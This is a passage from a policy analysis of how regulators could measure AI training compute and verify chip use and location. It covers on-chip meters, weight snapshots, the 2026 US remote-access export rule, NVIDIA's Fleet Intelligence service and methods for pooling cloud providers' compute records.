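This conflict can probably be solved technically, because secrets leak mainly through frequent, detailed readings. A manufacturer could have protected firmware add up the operations in each number format and put one total a day in the signed report. A daily total would reveal little about a model's design, but it would include recomputation, which the EU doesn't count. Until chips can do this, a regulator could use the attested number of chips to calculate an upper limit on the compute used. Alternatively, the developer could run an approved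 program inside the confidential virtual machine that counts training tokens and applies the model-based formula.

### A log that follows the data

Petrie and Aarne propose a more ambitious meter as part of a design called FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees). All data entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through a small "guarantee processor" with a published design. This processor would sit in a casing that reveals tampering or disables the chip in response.

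Such a meter must avoid counting the same work twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each message carried only a running total, chip A would add the 3,000 it received to its own 2,000 and get 5,000 instead of the correct total of 3,000.

FlexHEG's log keeps a separate count for each chip:

1. Each chip restarts, which clears its memory, and receives a new session number with a count of zero.
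2. When a chip sends data, its guarantee processor attaches the whole log.
3. The guarantee processor at the other end adds any chips missing from its own log. For chips already listed, it keeps the higher count.
4. The sum of all the entries gives the operations that could have contributed to the result.

In the example, chip A's log would list 2,000 operations for A and 1,000 for B. Each entry needs 16 bytes for the session number and 12 for the count, so a log would take about 30 megabytes for a million chips and about 0.1 megabytes for 4,000. Training moves gigabytes between chips, so the extra traffic would be small. The separate entries would also prevent double counting in merged models.

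The log's total wouldn't quite match the legal one. It would include recomputation if the chip's own counter did, and it could miss work whose results never left a chip. Petrie and Aarne give the example of failed attempts at generating synthetic reasoning, which count towards the EU total. Data from outside the cluster needs separate treatment because another model may have produced it. The guarantee processor would record a fingerprint of that data, and an auditor would later vouch for its source.

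The log is a sketch of how to add up operation counts, and it doesn't solve the problem of obtaining them. A FlexHEG prototype measures power, but Petrie and Aarne assume that each guarantee processor can already count the operations on its own chip. They suggest performance counters, the chip's instructions or power draw as possible sources, which brings back the measurement problems described earlier.

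### Allowances built into the chip

James Petrie has also designed a meter that would sit inside the chip. As Ansari describes it, thousands of small security blocks would each hold a usage allowance that falls with every authorised computation. When the allowance ran out, the block would stop part of the chip from working until an authority issued a new licence. With fewer than 40,000 transistors per block, 10,000 blocks would occupy less than 1 percent of an H100. Ansari suspects the blocks will need more transistors than this once designers add the necessary protections.

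An allowance works better for enforcing a cap than for enforcing a reporting duty. It limits what one chip can do, whereas the laws described earlier apply to the total compute that went into one model. A chip's allowance might be used on five models, and a model might use the allowances of 10,000 chips, so someone would still have to work out how much each chip contributed to each model. Allowances also give whoever issues the licences the power to switch off other people's hardware. Many countries would reject that if the issuer were a foreign government.

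The cheapest option would be to adapt the counters that chips already have. Ansari considers this the weakest option against a determined cheat, because manufacturers designed the counters for debugging. Ansari still thinks it could be useful for domestic regulation where cloud providers cooperate, but prefers an enclosed processor like FlexHEG's for international agreements.

### Snapshots of the model

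A chip could instead record what it was working on. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes firmware that occasionally pauses a chip at a random moment and copies the model weights held in its memory. The developer keeps the copy, while the chip stores only a fingerprint of it or sends the fingerprint to a trusted server. The developer also keeps a transcript of each training run, with the data, settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors later pick chips at random, read the fingerprints and ask for the transcript that explains each one.

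The number of inspections depends on how many chips took part. Suppose a company owns 100,000 H100s and an inspector is looking for about 10^25 operations of training. Spread over a year at full speed, that work would occupy about 314 chips. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, about 95 percent of those chips will have saved at least one in any 30-day period. The chance that a randomly chosen chip holds relevant evidence is therefore

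(314 ÷ 100,000) × 0.95 ≈ 0.003

After 770 inspections, the chance of missing the run is about 0.997^770, or 10 percent. For a run of 1.27 × 10^26 operations, 60 inspections a year would be enough. Snapshots taken before a model reaches the legal limit don't show a violation, so the calculation covers only the work done afterwards. With a limit of 10^25 operations, the 90 percent chance of detection applies to a model that reaches 2 × 10^25.

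Shavit also estimated how many inspectors it would take to monitor ten million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100. Finding a run of about 10^25 operations within 30 days of its end would take roughly 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 in 2021.

A snapshot connects a particular chip to a particular model, which neither attestation nor an allowance can do. The transcript would also let inspectors check compliance with rules about training data and methods. But the firmware has to find the weights in memory and distinguish AI training from other work, such as climate modelling. Inspectors also need an affordable way to confirm that a transcript is genuine. Repeating the whole run would cost as much as the original and might not give identical results. Developers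 also don't want to reveal their data. Shavit presents these as open problems, and in 2026 Ansari still rated the approach as needing research.

### How long new hardware would take

Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms like these, and that the new chips would take another four years to spread widely enough. If work began now, they would reach that point between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Petrie and Aarne estimate a similar range of 3.7 to 7.9 years for hardware built into the accelerator. They allow one to four years to change the designs, and 2.7 to 3.9 more before older chips stop being useful for frontier training.

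Petrie and Aarne aimed for large-scale deployment by 2027, which now looks out of reach. Their faster option is to replace a part that technicians can swap, such as the network card. Amazon already puts its own network cards in NVIDIA's 72-GPU systems. A network card can observe the data sent through it and read the accelerator's memory, and one design might work with accelerators from several manufacturers.

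### Rechecking samples on ordinary processors

A regulator could use the TEEs in ordinary processors instead of waiting for new accelerators. Jin and colleagues built a system that uses them, AFTUNE, for customers who pay a cloud provider to fine-tune a model and want proof that the provider did the work as agreed. The training runs on normal, unprotected accelerators. AFTUNE divides it into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model for a few training steps, and sends the customer fingerprints of the data at the edges of each block. Afterwards, the customer chooses some blocks, and a TEE on an ordinary processor repeats their calculations and compares the results.

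Recording the fingerprints lengthened training by 11 to 28 percent for a model with 14 billion parameters and by 18 to 36 percent for one with 8 billion. Larger blocks reduced this slowdown but took longer to recheck, up to about two minutes each for the 14-billion-parameter model. Storage is a bigger obstacle. For that model, even the setting that needed the least storage used 179 gigabytes for every 2,048 training examples, so 100 million examples would need almost nine petabytes.

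The check is more likely to find a false block when more blocks are false. If 100 of 1,000 blocks are false, rechecking ten at random has about a 65 percent chance of finding one, and rechecking 50 has a chance above 99 percent. If only one is false, rechecking 50 has a 5 percent chance of finding it. Jin and colleagues recommend that customers choose which blocks to recheck only after the provider has committed to all the fingerprints, and that they concentrate on the parts of training that matter most to them.

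A regulator could adapt this method to count compute. If the blocks form an unbroken chain from the starting weights to the finished model, the regulator could get the number of training steps from the chain and the operations per step from the model's size. The total would be tied to one identifiable model, unlike a reading from a chip. It wouldn't include earlier work such as generating synthetic data, which would need its own records.

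The method should also work across different chips, since the accelerators don't need TEEs, but Jin and colleagues tested it only with NVIDIA's CUDA software. Different chips round numbers slightly differently, so the comparison has to allow for small errors. A regulator would need tests on TPUs, Trainium and Ascend to decide how much error to allow.

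## Checking who uses the chips and where they are

A signed report can prove that a chip is a genuine H100, but it doesn't show which country the chip is in or which company is renting it. US export law now depends on both facts. Since 19 November 2026, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), has restricted how much computing power foreign data centres can rent to companies from China and certain other countries. The rule puts duties on the companies that supply, own and run the chips, rather than on AI developers as the laws in the first section do.

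### The 12 million TPP trigger

A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre abroad if it has "knowledge" that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" of computing power to restricted companies. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in "Country Group D:5", the US list of countries under an arms embargo. The list includes China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 others, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), so a Shenzhen company's subsidiary in Singapore is restricted.

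Total processing performance (TPP) is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. For an H100 in BF16, that is 989 × 16 = 15,824. The result is the same in FP8 because the chip runs twice as fast on numbers with half as many bits. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips in a group.

| Chip | Peak BF16 speed (TFLOP/s) | TPP | Chips needed to exceed 12 million |
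|---|---|---|---|
| H100, SXM version | 989 | 15,824 | 759 |
| H100, PCIe version | 757 | 12,112 | 991 |
| B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | 334 |
| TPU v5p | 459 | 7,344 | 1,634 |

The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, gives a similar figure of about 750 H100s. At eight chips per server, 95 servers are enough to exceed the limit. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the threshold notably low. The Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced and has now withdrawn, would have let companies export more than twice as much without a licence.

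### Why capacity is easier to check than operations

Twelve million TPP corresponds to 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second in BF16, less than a hundredth of the cluster threshold in Executive Order 14110. This limit restricts how fast a company can compute, but not for how long. A restricted company could stay within it by using 758 H100s and, at 40 percent utilisation, still train a model past the EU's higher threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about 386 days. A customer who rented 100,000 H100s for one hour would exceed the limit more than 130 times over, while performing only about 1.4 × 10^23 operations.

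The limit is a crude guide to what a customer can train, but a cloud can apply it without most of the measurements described in earlier sections. The cloud doesn't need to know utilisation, number formats or which jobs belong to which model, only how many chips each customer can use, which its quotas and reservations already show. It can also refuse the 759th H100 before the customer uses it, whereas it can only count operations once the work has begun.

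Counting chips is harder when customers share them. A service that answers questions for thousands of companies may use the same machines for all of them, so no chip is used only by a restricted company. The operator would need a method for assigning capacity to each customer, such as its share of requests at the busiest time. BIS would have to say whether it accepts that method.

### Changes after delivery and linked sites

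Unlike an ordinary export check, this one continues after the chips arrive. BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a new transfer, even if the chips stay in the same building. As Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) explains, an operator that acquired its chips lawfully may later need a licence because a customer has expanded. The operator therefore has to repeat the check whenever it changes a quota, signs a customer or learns of a change in ownership.

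A customer can exceed the limit even if its chips are split between sites. The rule counts access across "linked data centres", which are facilities whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. Suppose a restricted company rents 500 H100s at one site and 300 at another. The sites supply 7.9 million and 4.7 million TPP, each below the limit, but if they are linked, their combined 12.7 million exceeds it and the rule applies.

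If two unrelated restricted companies rent the 500 and the 300, the rule doesn't clearly settle whether the operator must add them together, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. A cautious operator would add them until BIS clarifies the point. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the capacity that serves restricted customers from the rest. This would also make the total much easier to audit.

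### When a data centre won't answer

Suppliers must obtain enough information about how a data centre checks its customers, including whether restricted parties own or control any of them. If the data centre can't or won't provide this information, the law presumes that the supplier has "knowledge" of prohibited use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before going ahead. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes this as an affirmative duty to get the information and be able to produce it.

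This rule has a default for missing data, unlike the reporting duty coded in the second section. If a data centre's answers are incomplete, the supplier's software should return "do not ship without a licence".

The operator's own calculation can still use a range. Suppose restricted companies rent 500 H100s from the operator and a customer of unknown ownership rents 400. The total could be anywhere from 7.9 million to 14.2 million TPP, depending on who owns that customer. Since the limit falls within this range, the engine should refer the case to a person, who would try to find out who the owner is.

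### Recommender systems and the February deadline

The licence requirement doesn't apply to computing power that a data centre provides only for "commercial recommender systems", software that ranks or suggests products and content on shopping sites and social media. The system must be designed and used only for that purpose, and the supplier must file a report with BIS. WilmerHale notes that the definition excludes any system designed or used to generate new content.

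An operator would struggle to verify this by observing the job from outside. The classifiers described earlier separate training from inference, but recommender systems are trained too, so a result of "training" could mean either a permitted recommender or a prohibited language model. The operator would need a declaration from the customer, a contract that forbids other uses and probably an inspection of the software. A customer that adds a chatbot to a cluster it declared for recommendations could lose the exemption.

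Data centres that were already supplying a "significant volume" of computing power to restricted companies must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or face future export restrictions. Filing an application by then is not enough, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The rule doesn't define "significant volume" for this purpose, though WilmerHale thinks BIS probably means the 12 million threshold.

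### The rule as a list of data fields

| Field | Where the data come from | Can software fill it in? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip model, quantity and TPP | Purchase records and a table of chip types | Yes |
| Chips each customer can use | Quotas, reservations and contracts | Yes, unless customers share chips |
| Site of each chip | Inventory, location checks and visits | Partly |
| Links between sites | Network and scheduler records | Partly; an engineer must judge whether they work as one system |
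| Customer's legal identity | Registration number and company register | Mostly |
| Headquarters of the ultimate parent | Ownership filings, contracts and interviews | Only in simple cases |
| Companies the customer is working for | Customer's contracts and statements | No |
| Recommender use only | Declaration, contract and inspection | No |
| Data centre's reply to its supplier | Due-diligence file | Software can detect a missing reply; a person must judge a weak one |
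| Licence number, scope and expiry date | BIS licence | Yes |

The field for other companies exists because the rule reaches beyond the direct customer. According to Holland & Knight, the rule also covers a data centre that serves an unrestricted customer if that customer trains or helps train models for a restricted company, or supplies models to it. A cloud's control plane has no record of its customers' contracts with other companies. Software can require an answer and a date before approving more capacity, but investigators have to decide whether the answer is true.

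Some of these fields already have a legal reporting format. A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who will use them. Recipients with a US headquarters or parent are exempt if the supplier files monthly shipment reports. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists the contents of these reports, which include the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any additional end users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. Data centres could reuse these definitions for their own records, but they would have to add the chips each customer can use, because shipment reports have no field for that.

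### Finding the ultimate parent

An identity check starts with documents and ends, in difficult cases, with an investigation:

1. The provider collects the customer's legal name, registration number, address and owners, and compares them with the official company register.
2. Software searches government lists of restricted parties for the company, its owners and its directors.
3. For every company among the owners, the provider asks who owns or controls it, and repeats the question until it reaches a company that no other company controls.
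4. The provider records where that company has its headquarters, with the evidence and the date.
5. A reviewer examines gaps and contradictions, and the provider repeats the check when ownership or the lists change.

The third step can go wrong if software only multiplies ownership percentages. Suppose a company in Shenzhen owns 80 percent of a holding company, which owns 60 percent of a cloud customer in Singapore. Multiplying the two gives the Shenzhen company a 48 percent interest, so a program that flags only interests above 50 percent would clear the customer. But the Shenzhen company controls the holding company, which controls the customer, so the customer's ultimate parent is in China. The program should follow control from one company to the next instead of multiplying shares.

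Even a correct program needs data that registers may not hold. A shareholder with 40 percent of a company might control it through a right to appoint most of its directors, and that right might appear only in a private agreement. Holland & Knight reads the rule's guidance as requiring suppliers to consider control as well as ownership. The rule also depends on where a company is headquartered, and a company may be registered in one country but run from another. Providers should therefore store the reasons for each conclusion as well as a country code.

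Official lists change often, so checking customers only at sign-up isn't enough. On 23 November 2026, the US added seven companies from Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to its Entity List of companies that need extra export licences, according to federal notices in PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* (2025). BIS has also suspended a separate expansion of controls to affiliates of listed companies until 10 January 2027. If the suspension ends then, some customers could become restricted immediately, even if their ownership hasn't changed. The coded rule needs a version ready for that date.

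A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register made rigorous customer checks a condition of selling H200-class chips to China, so that recipients would prevent unauthorised remote access. Repeating such checks across many clouds raises the problem of sharing customer records between competitors.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

Customer checks rely on the chips still being in the data centre that bought them, but chips are sometimes moved. *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers* reports that servers with NVIDIA's Blackwell chips turned up in a Shanghai data centre, and that their manufacturer, Gigabyte, confirmed it had originally shipped them to a customer in Malaysia. The buyer's inventory would not reliably reveal such a move. GPS doesn't help much either, because its signals don't penetrate data-centre walls well and are easy to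 fake.

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes an alternative that uses trusted "landmark" servers at known places. A landmark sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with the attestation key described in the previous section, and the landmark measures the delay. Light in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the greatest possible distance in kilometres is

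200 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

A reply over fibre after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within about 1,000 kilometres of the landmark. Suppose the landmark is in Singapore and the chip should be just across the border in Malaysia. A reply from Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, would take at least 38 milliseconds over fibre, so a 10-millisecond reply rules Shanghai out. Several landmarks in different places can narrow the area, because the chip has to be within range of all of them. Radio signals travel through air at about 300 kilometres per millisecond, faster than light in fibre, so a verifier that can't confirm the route should use 1,500 kilometres as the limit for a 10-millisecond reply.

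A slow reply proves much less than a fast one, because an indirect cable route, network congestion or the time the chip takes to sign the message can all add delay. Software should therefore record a slow reply as "location unconfirmed", not as "abroad". The operator could repeat the test at a quiet hour or use a nearer landmark before anyone sends an inspector.

Delay checks are also accurate only to about 20 miles at best, according to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, as reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell Malaysia from Shanghai, but not one data centre from another in the same city. If a site is 20 miles from a border, even the best result might not show which country it is in. A chip that is switched off gives no reading.

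More importantly for the remote access rule, a chip's location doesn't identify its user. A restricted company can rent a chip that never leaves Malaysia, and the delay that a location check measures will be the same as for any other customer. Location checks help enforce rules on where chips may go, but restricting who may use them requires customer checks and quotas.

### NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence

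NVIDIA already has a monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, that could support such checks. It is free for owners, operators and cloud tenants of NVIDIA's data-centre chips. A program on each server collects data on power, temperature, utilisation, memory bandwidth, errors and the links between chips. It sends the data to a cloud service that NVIDIA manages. According to NVIDIA, the program can read data but can't change the server's settings, and its code is open source so that customers can check what it collects.

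The service also runs attestation checks daily or on demand. These checks work on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but not on Hopper chips, such as the H100. The limit may come from the service rather than the chip, because H100s can sign reports and Transformer describes a successful demonstration of delay checks on them. Until NVIDIA extends the service to Hopper, it can't provide signed identities for many of the chips clouds already own.

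Fleet Intelligence began as an optional tool. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced a wider export compliance programme, under which it will require "neoclouds" (specialist companies that mainly rent out accelerators) outside the United States to use the service. Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony* says the purpose is to let them "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits". The service covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. NVIDIA will also keep visiting customers after delivery to check that the chips are still there.

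The available sources don't give enough detail to judge how strong the check is. NVIDIA's technical description of the service doesn't explain how the service determines location. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says it uses server data and communication delays, but TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that NVIDIA has announced neither the exact audit method nor a start date. TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* reports that the company also hasn't disclosed penalties for clouds that don't comply.

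The figure of 100,000 includes only chips that report to the service, but an auditor looking for diverted chips needs to know which ones don't. NVIDIA or the server's manufacturer could compare the serial numbers sold to each cloud with those reporting, then visit the sites with unexplained gaps. BIS should be able to repeat that comparison, because NVIDIA sells the chips, runs the verifier and would lose business if it found too many problems.

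To apply the remote access rule, a cloud would still have to combine Fleet Intelligence's data with its own records of quotas and customers.

### Chips from other manufacturers

The remote access rule covers advanced chips from any maker, based on their performance and classification, but Fleet Intelligence covers only NVIDIA hardware. A cloud that also rents out AMD accelerators needs another source of evidence for those chips. Delay checks require a chip that can sign its replies, and no non-NVIDIA accelerator in the previous section's table has been confirmed to do this.

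One way to locate a server with such accelerators is through its main processor. Intel and AMD processors with trusted execution environments can already sign reports, so a landmark could time a reply from the processor. That would locate the server but wouldn't prove which accelerators were inside, so an inspector would have to check a sample of machines against the inventory. For Google's and Amazon's own chips, an auditor could start with site visits and the companies' site records. All of these methods should give a policy engine the same few fields: the chip's identifier, the area it must be in, the method used, the time and the result, which can be "not available".

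### Objections and the Chip Security Act

The rule's legal basis is in dispute. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) recounts that BIS advised in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing capacity through a cloud was not subject to export rules. BIS later supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it authority over such access. Congress hasn't passed the bill, and WilmerHale questions whether BIS can legally impose every part of the rule without it. Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) reports that NVIDIA supports the rule but has also asked Congress to authorise it by statute.

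BIS replies that the rule is a logical extension of existing controls. The agency already required a licence to send advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, and the new licence still applies to hardware. That argument is fairly strong for new shipments, where the supplier is exporting something and knows how the buyer will use it, but weaker for chips that have been in a foreign data centre for years. WilmerHale points out that the rule doesn't identify which prohibition a licence for existing services would lift.

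BIS also maintains that an older rule already covered some of these arrangements, including those where a restricted company uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. It advises companies that broke that rule to disclose the violation. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks the idea that the ban had existed since 2023 without anyone noticing, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past arrangements contestable. Operators should therefore keep old customer and capacity records, even for services they have ended.

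Chinese authorities have raised a different objection, that chips with tracking features might contain backdoors. A delay check does not need the ability to switch a chip off or read its data. NVIDIA has said that its chips contain no kill switches or backdoors, and TechSpot reports that Fleet Intelligence cannot disable a GPU. These points address fears of sabotage better than fears of surveillance. When the service was optional, NVIDIA stressed that it included no hardware tracking technology, according to Converge Digest. Now the company is promoting it as a way to verify location, and some foreign clouds will have to send operating data to an American company. A separate location service that collected only a signed identity and a delay would be easier to defend.

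Suppliers object to the cost. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at the NVIDIA reseller International Computer Concepts, told Martin that honest customers in Malaysia who had already passed background checks now faced a new layer of compliance. He was still willing to adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped those customers get approval. The location checks look cheap. Transformer cites estimates from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, that the firmware update would cost less than $1 million. The checks would also need 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 each a year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Tracing owners and rewriting contracts will probably cost the industry far more, because people have to repeat that work for every new customer.

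The Chip Security Act would make location checks mandatory. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and members of both parties introduced a matching bill in the House. As introduced, it would take effect 180 days after enactment and leave the choice of method open. The Semiconductor Industry Association and other trade groups called its tracking requirements burdensome and asked for a feasibility study first. Critics also argued that 180 days was too short because major changes to a chip take two to three years. But James Petrie, who co-designed the meter described in the previous section, told Transformer that NVIDIA's processors already contain the key needed for tracking. By one estimate, a software-based rollout could take as little as six months.

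NVIDIA's new requirement is a company policy and doesn't depend on the bill. If NVIDIA publishes how often the checks succeed, Congress will have some evidence about feasibility. But NVIDIA can relax its policy, which doesn't cover American clouds with data centres abroad or other manufacturers' chips. A statute could cover all of these and require manufacturers to report in the same format.

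## Combining records from competing providers

The remote access rule adds up a customer's chips only within one data centre or a group of linked ones. A rule on training compute needs a wider count, because a developer can train one model using several unrelated providers. In the earlier two-provider example, each provider supplied about half of the model's compute. Each half was well below the EU's 10^25 threshold, but the total was above it.

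The developer can add the two figures, and probably already does. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) expects frontier AI companies to track their compute meticulously to manage costs and plan ahead. Pooling the providers' records would let someone else check the developer's total.

Heim and colleagues sort the data that could support such a check into five categories. The table adds who normally holds each category of data, and a last row for the figure needed to apply the law.

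| Data | Developer | Provider | Chip maker | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's name, address and payment details | Yes | Yes, but customers can falsify some of them | Knows the cloud that bought the chips, rarely its customers | Only in some licence files |
| Billing data: chips rented and hours used | For all its providers | For its own machines | No | Only on request |
| Cluster data: power and network traffic | Partly | Yes | Some, through monitoring services | No |
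| Node data: chip and memory activity | Yes | Often | Some, through monitoring services | No |
| Code, training data and settings | Yes | No | No | Some, in the developer's documentation |
| One model's total across all providers | Yes | No | No | Only the developer's estimate |

US export rules are starting to change the entries in the last two columns. Besides the supplier checks described in the previous section, the January 2026 rule on chip sales to China requires licence applicants to identify remote customers in China, Russia and several other countries, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Neither requirement produces a compute total.

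Providers' figures are also hard to add together because, as Heim and colleagues noted, their billing methods are unpublished. Reporting on carbon emissions is similarly uneven. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026) notes that AWS gives customers emissions figures by service and region, while Microsoft offers no separate figure for AI services such as Azure OpenAI. Providers need a single definition of a chip-hour before anyone pools their compute records.

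### Why providers keep their records secret

Cloud providers promise not to inspect their customers' work. Few developers would rent chips without that promise, because their code and model weights may be their most valuable property and the provider may sell a rival model. A provider can still total the compute a customer uses without breaking the promise. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) points out that providers already have the type of chip and the number of chip-hours from billing.

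Usage records also reveal providers' own trade secrets, including how full a data centre is, who its largest customers are and how much each one buys. A competitor could use this information to poach a customer or to raise its own prices when the provider is short of capacity. This is a good reason not to share the records with other providers, but a weaker reason to withhold them from a regulator with a duty of confidentiality.

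Privacy law adds limits that a provider can't waive. Customer files contain names, card details and IP addresses, and European law restricts sending such data abroad, to protect people from misuse and foreign surveillance. The European Court of Justice has struck down two successive arrangements for transferring data to the United States. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 can conflict with these restrictions because it lets US authorities demand data that American providers store in other countries.

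A record containing only a company number, a model identifier and a compute total would leave out most personal data. Governments might still object to a foreign regulator tracking their companies' AI projects. Heim and colleagues suggest that American providers could report a foreign customer to its own government, which would agree to share some of the information with the United States.

### Three designs compared

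Regulators could get a combined total in three ways. There appear to be no published cost estimates for any of them, so the last column lists only the main expenses. The joint calculation has two rows because it can use either encryption or protected hardware.

| Design | Who must be trusted | Who sees each provider's figures | Main expenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports to a regulator | The regulator | The regulator | Analysts and a secure database |
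| Clearing house | The organisation that runs it | The clearing house, and the regulator in flagged cases | A new organisation and legal permission to share |
| Joint calculation under encryption | Separate operators, at least one of which must refuse to collude | Nobody else | Specialist software and audits of the inputs |
| Joint calculation in a TEE | The processor's manufacturer and whoever checks the program | Nobody else, if the hardware is secure | Software, attestation and audits of the inputs |

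### Reports to a regulator

Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, set out the simplest design, which they think BIS could introduce in about a year:

1. The provider collects allocation logs, bills and any available telemetry for each customer.
2. It estimates the compute with the hardware-based formula, using a default utilisation if it has no measurement.
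3. It adds up each customer's jobs and checks the result against the chip-hours it billed.
4. Twice a year, it sends the totals to BIS or an accredited auditor.

The regulator would then match customers across the reports and add up each customer's totals. This resembles the American rule that banks must report cash transactions above $10,000. Semafor's *White House could force cloud companies to disclose AI customers* made this comparison when the Biden administration was considering requiring reports from cloud companies.

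Reports every six months would be too slow for the EU's two-week deadline. The example model trained for 95 days, so the whole run could fit between two reports. Such reports would still help an auditor check a developer's notice afterwards.

A customer's total compute can also exceed what was used to train any one model. Egan and Heim estimate that a developer's overall use could be two to four times the compute of the training run, because developers also experiment and refine their models. A customer total of 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP might therefore come from developing a model whose training run used only 3 to 6 × 10^24 FLOP. The report should separately list each model the customer has declared, and anyone who sees a high customer total should ask about it before alleging a violation.

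Heim and colleagues mention a more private option, in which providers report only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. That wouldn't work for the example model, because neither provider would see anything suspicious in its own half.

The regulator needs enough staff to use the reports it receives. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for BIS in the 2027 fiscal year, and Avellar and Grunewald say that even this wouldn't fully close the agency's resource gap. Requiring reports only on customers whose use exceeds a high threshold would keep the number manageable.

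### A clearing house

Avellar and Grunewald think their audits would probably need a second element, a platform on which clouds share information. Their model is Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act, which lets banks exchange information about suspected money laundering. For compute, a clearing house could work as follows:

1. Every provider records its customers under a shared identifier.
2. When a customer's use passes a set fraction of the legal threshold, such as a tenth, the provider sends the clearing house the total, its error range and the dates.
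3. The clearing house asks the other providers for their totals for the same customer, however small.
4. It adds the figures and tells the regulator if the combined range reaches the threshold.

In the example, Provider A would file its first report after about a week. If Provider B's stage followed immediately, the combined estimate would pass 10^25 around day 75. With weekly updates, the regulator would learn this soon enough to check whether the developer filed its notice on time.

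Every other provider learns from the request in step 3 that the customer is doing something large elsewhere. The clearing house could avoid this by collecting totals for all large customers on a fixed schedule, but it would then hold more data.

Heim and colleagues found that cloud companies already exchange records with other companies to prevent fraud and reduce credit risk. Carnegie Endowment's *Cloud Providers* gives the example of a centre run by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, through which participating providers shared data on cyber incidents. But providers all benefit from learning about a new cyberattack, whereas a provider that reports a large customer may lose business. The law would therefore probably have to require providers to take part in a clearing house for compute records.

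### A joint calculation that hides the inputs

Secure multi-party computation lets several organisations calculate a result together without showing each other their data. The simplest version splits each number into random-looking pieces. Suppose two independent operators, such as an audit firm and a university, run the calculation. In units of 10^23 FLOP, Provider A's figure is 62 and Provider B's is 63. All sums return to zero at 1,000, as a clock does at 12.

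1. Provider A picks a random number, 900, for the audit firm and sends 162 to the university. The pieces add up to 1,062, which becomes 62.
2. Provider B picks 350 for the audit firm and sends 713 to the university. These add up to 1,063, which becomes 63.
3. The audit firm adds its pieces and gets 1,250, which becomes 250. The university adds its own and gets 875.
4. The two operators combine their results. The sum is 1,125, which becomes 125, or 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP.

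Neither operator can work out a provider's figure unless the two compare their pieces. But publishing the sum would let Provider A subtract its own 62 and learn that Provider B supplied 63. The calculation should therefore compare the hidden sum with the threshold and send only the answer to the regulator. It could use one total for the low ends of the providers' error ranges and another for the high ends, which would allow the same three answers as the fourteen-line rule.

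Hiding the providers' figures makes false ones harder to notice. Each provider should therefore also file a digital fingerprint of its figure, so that an auditor can later check the figure against the provider's bills.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) put the slowdown from encrypted calculation at several orders of magnitude and recommended the technique mainly for simple calculations. Speed shouldn't be an obstacle here, because the calculation only adds a few hundred totals and compares the sum with a threshold. *STAR* (2021), a system for collecting data from software users, aimed to process a million reports for less than a dollar. But it can't be used to enforce a compute rule, because it reveals a value once enough users have reported it, while the rule depends on the size of the sum.

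A trusted execution environment (TEE), which runs a protected program on an ordinary processor, is faster than an encrypted calculation and could handle messier data. The providers would check a signed report that the program is the one they agreed on, then encrypt their records and send them to it. However, a flaw in the processor might expose every provider's records at once.

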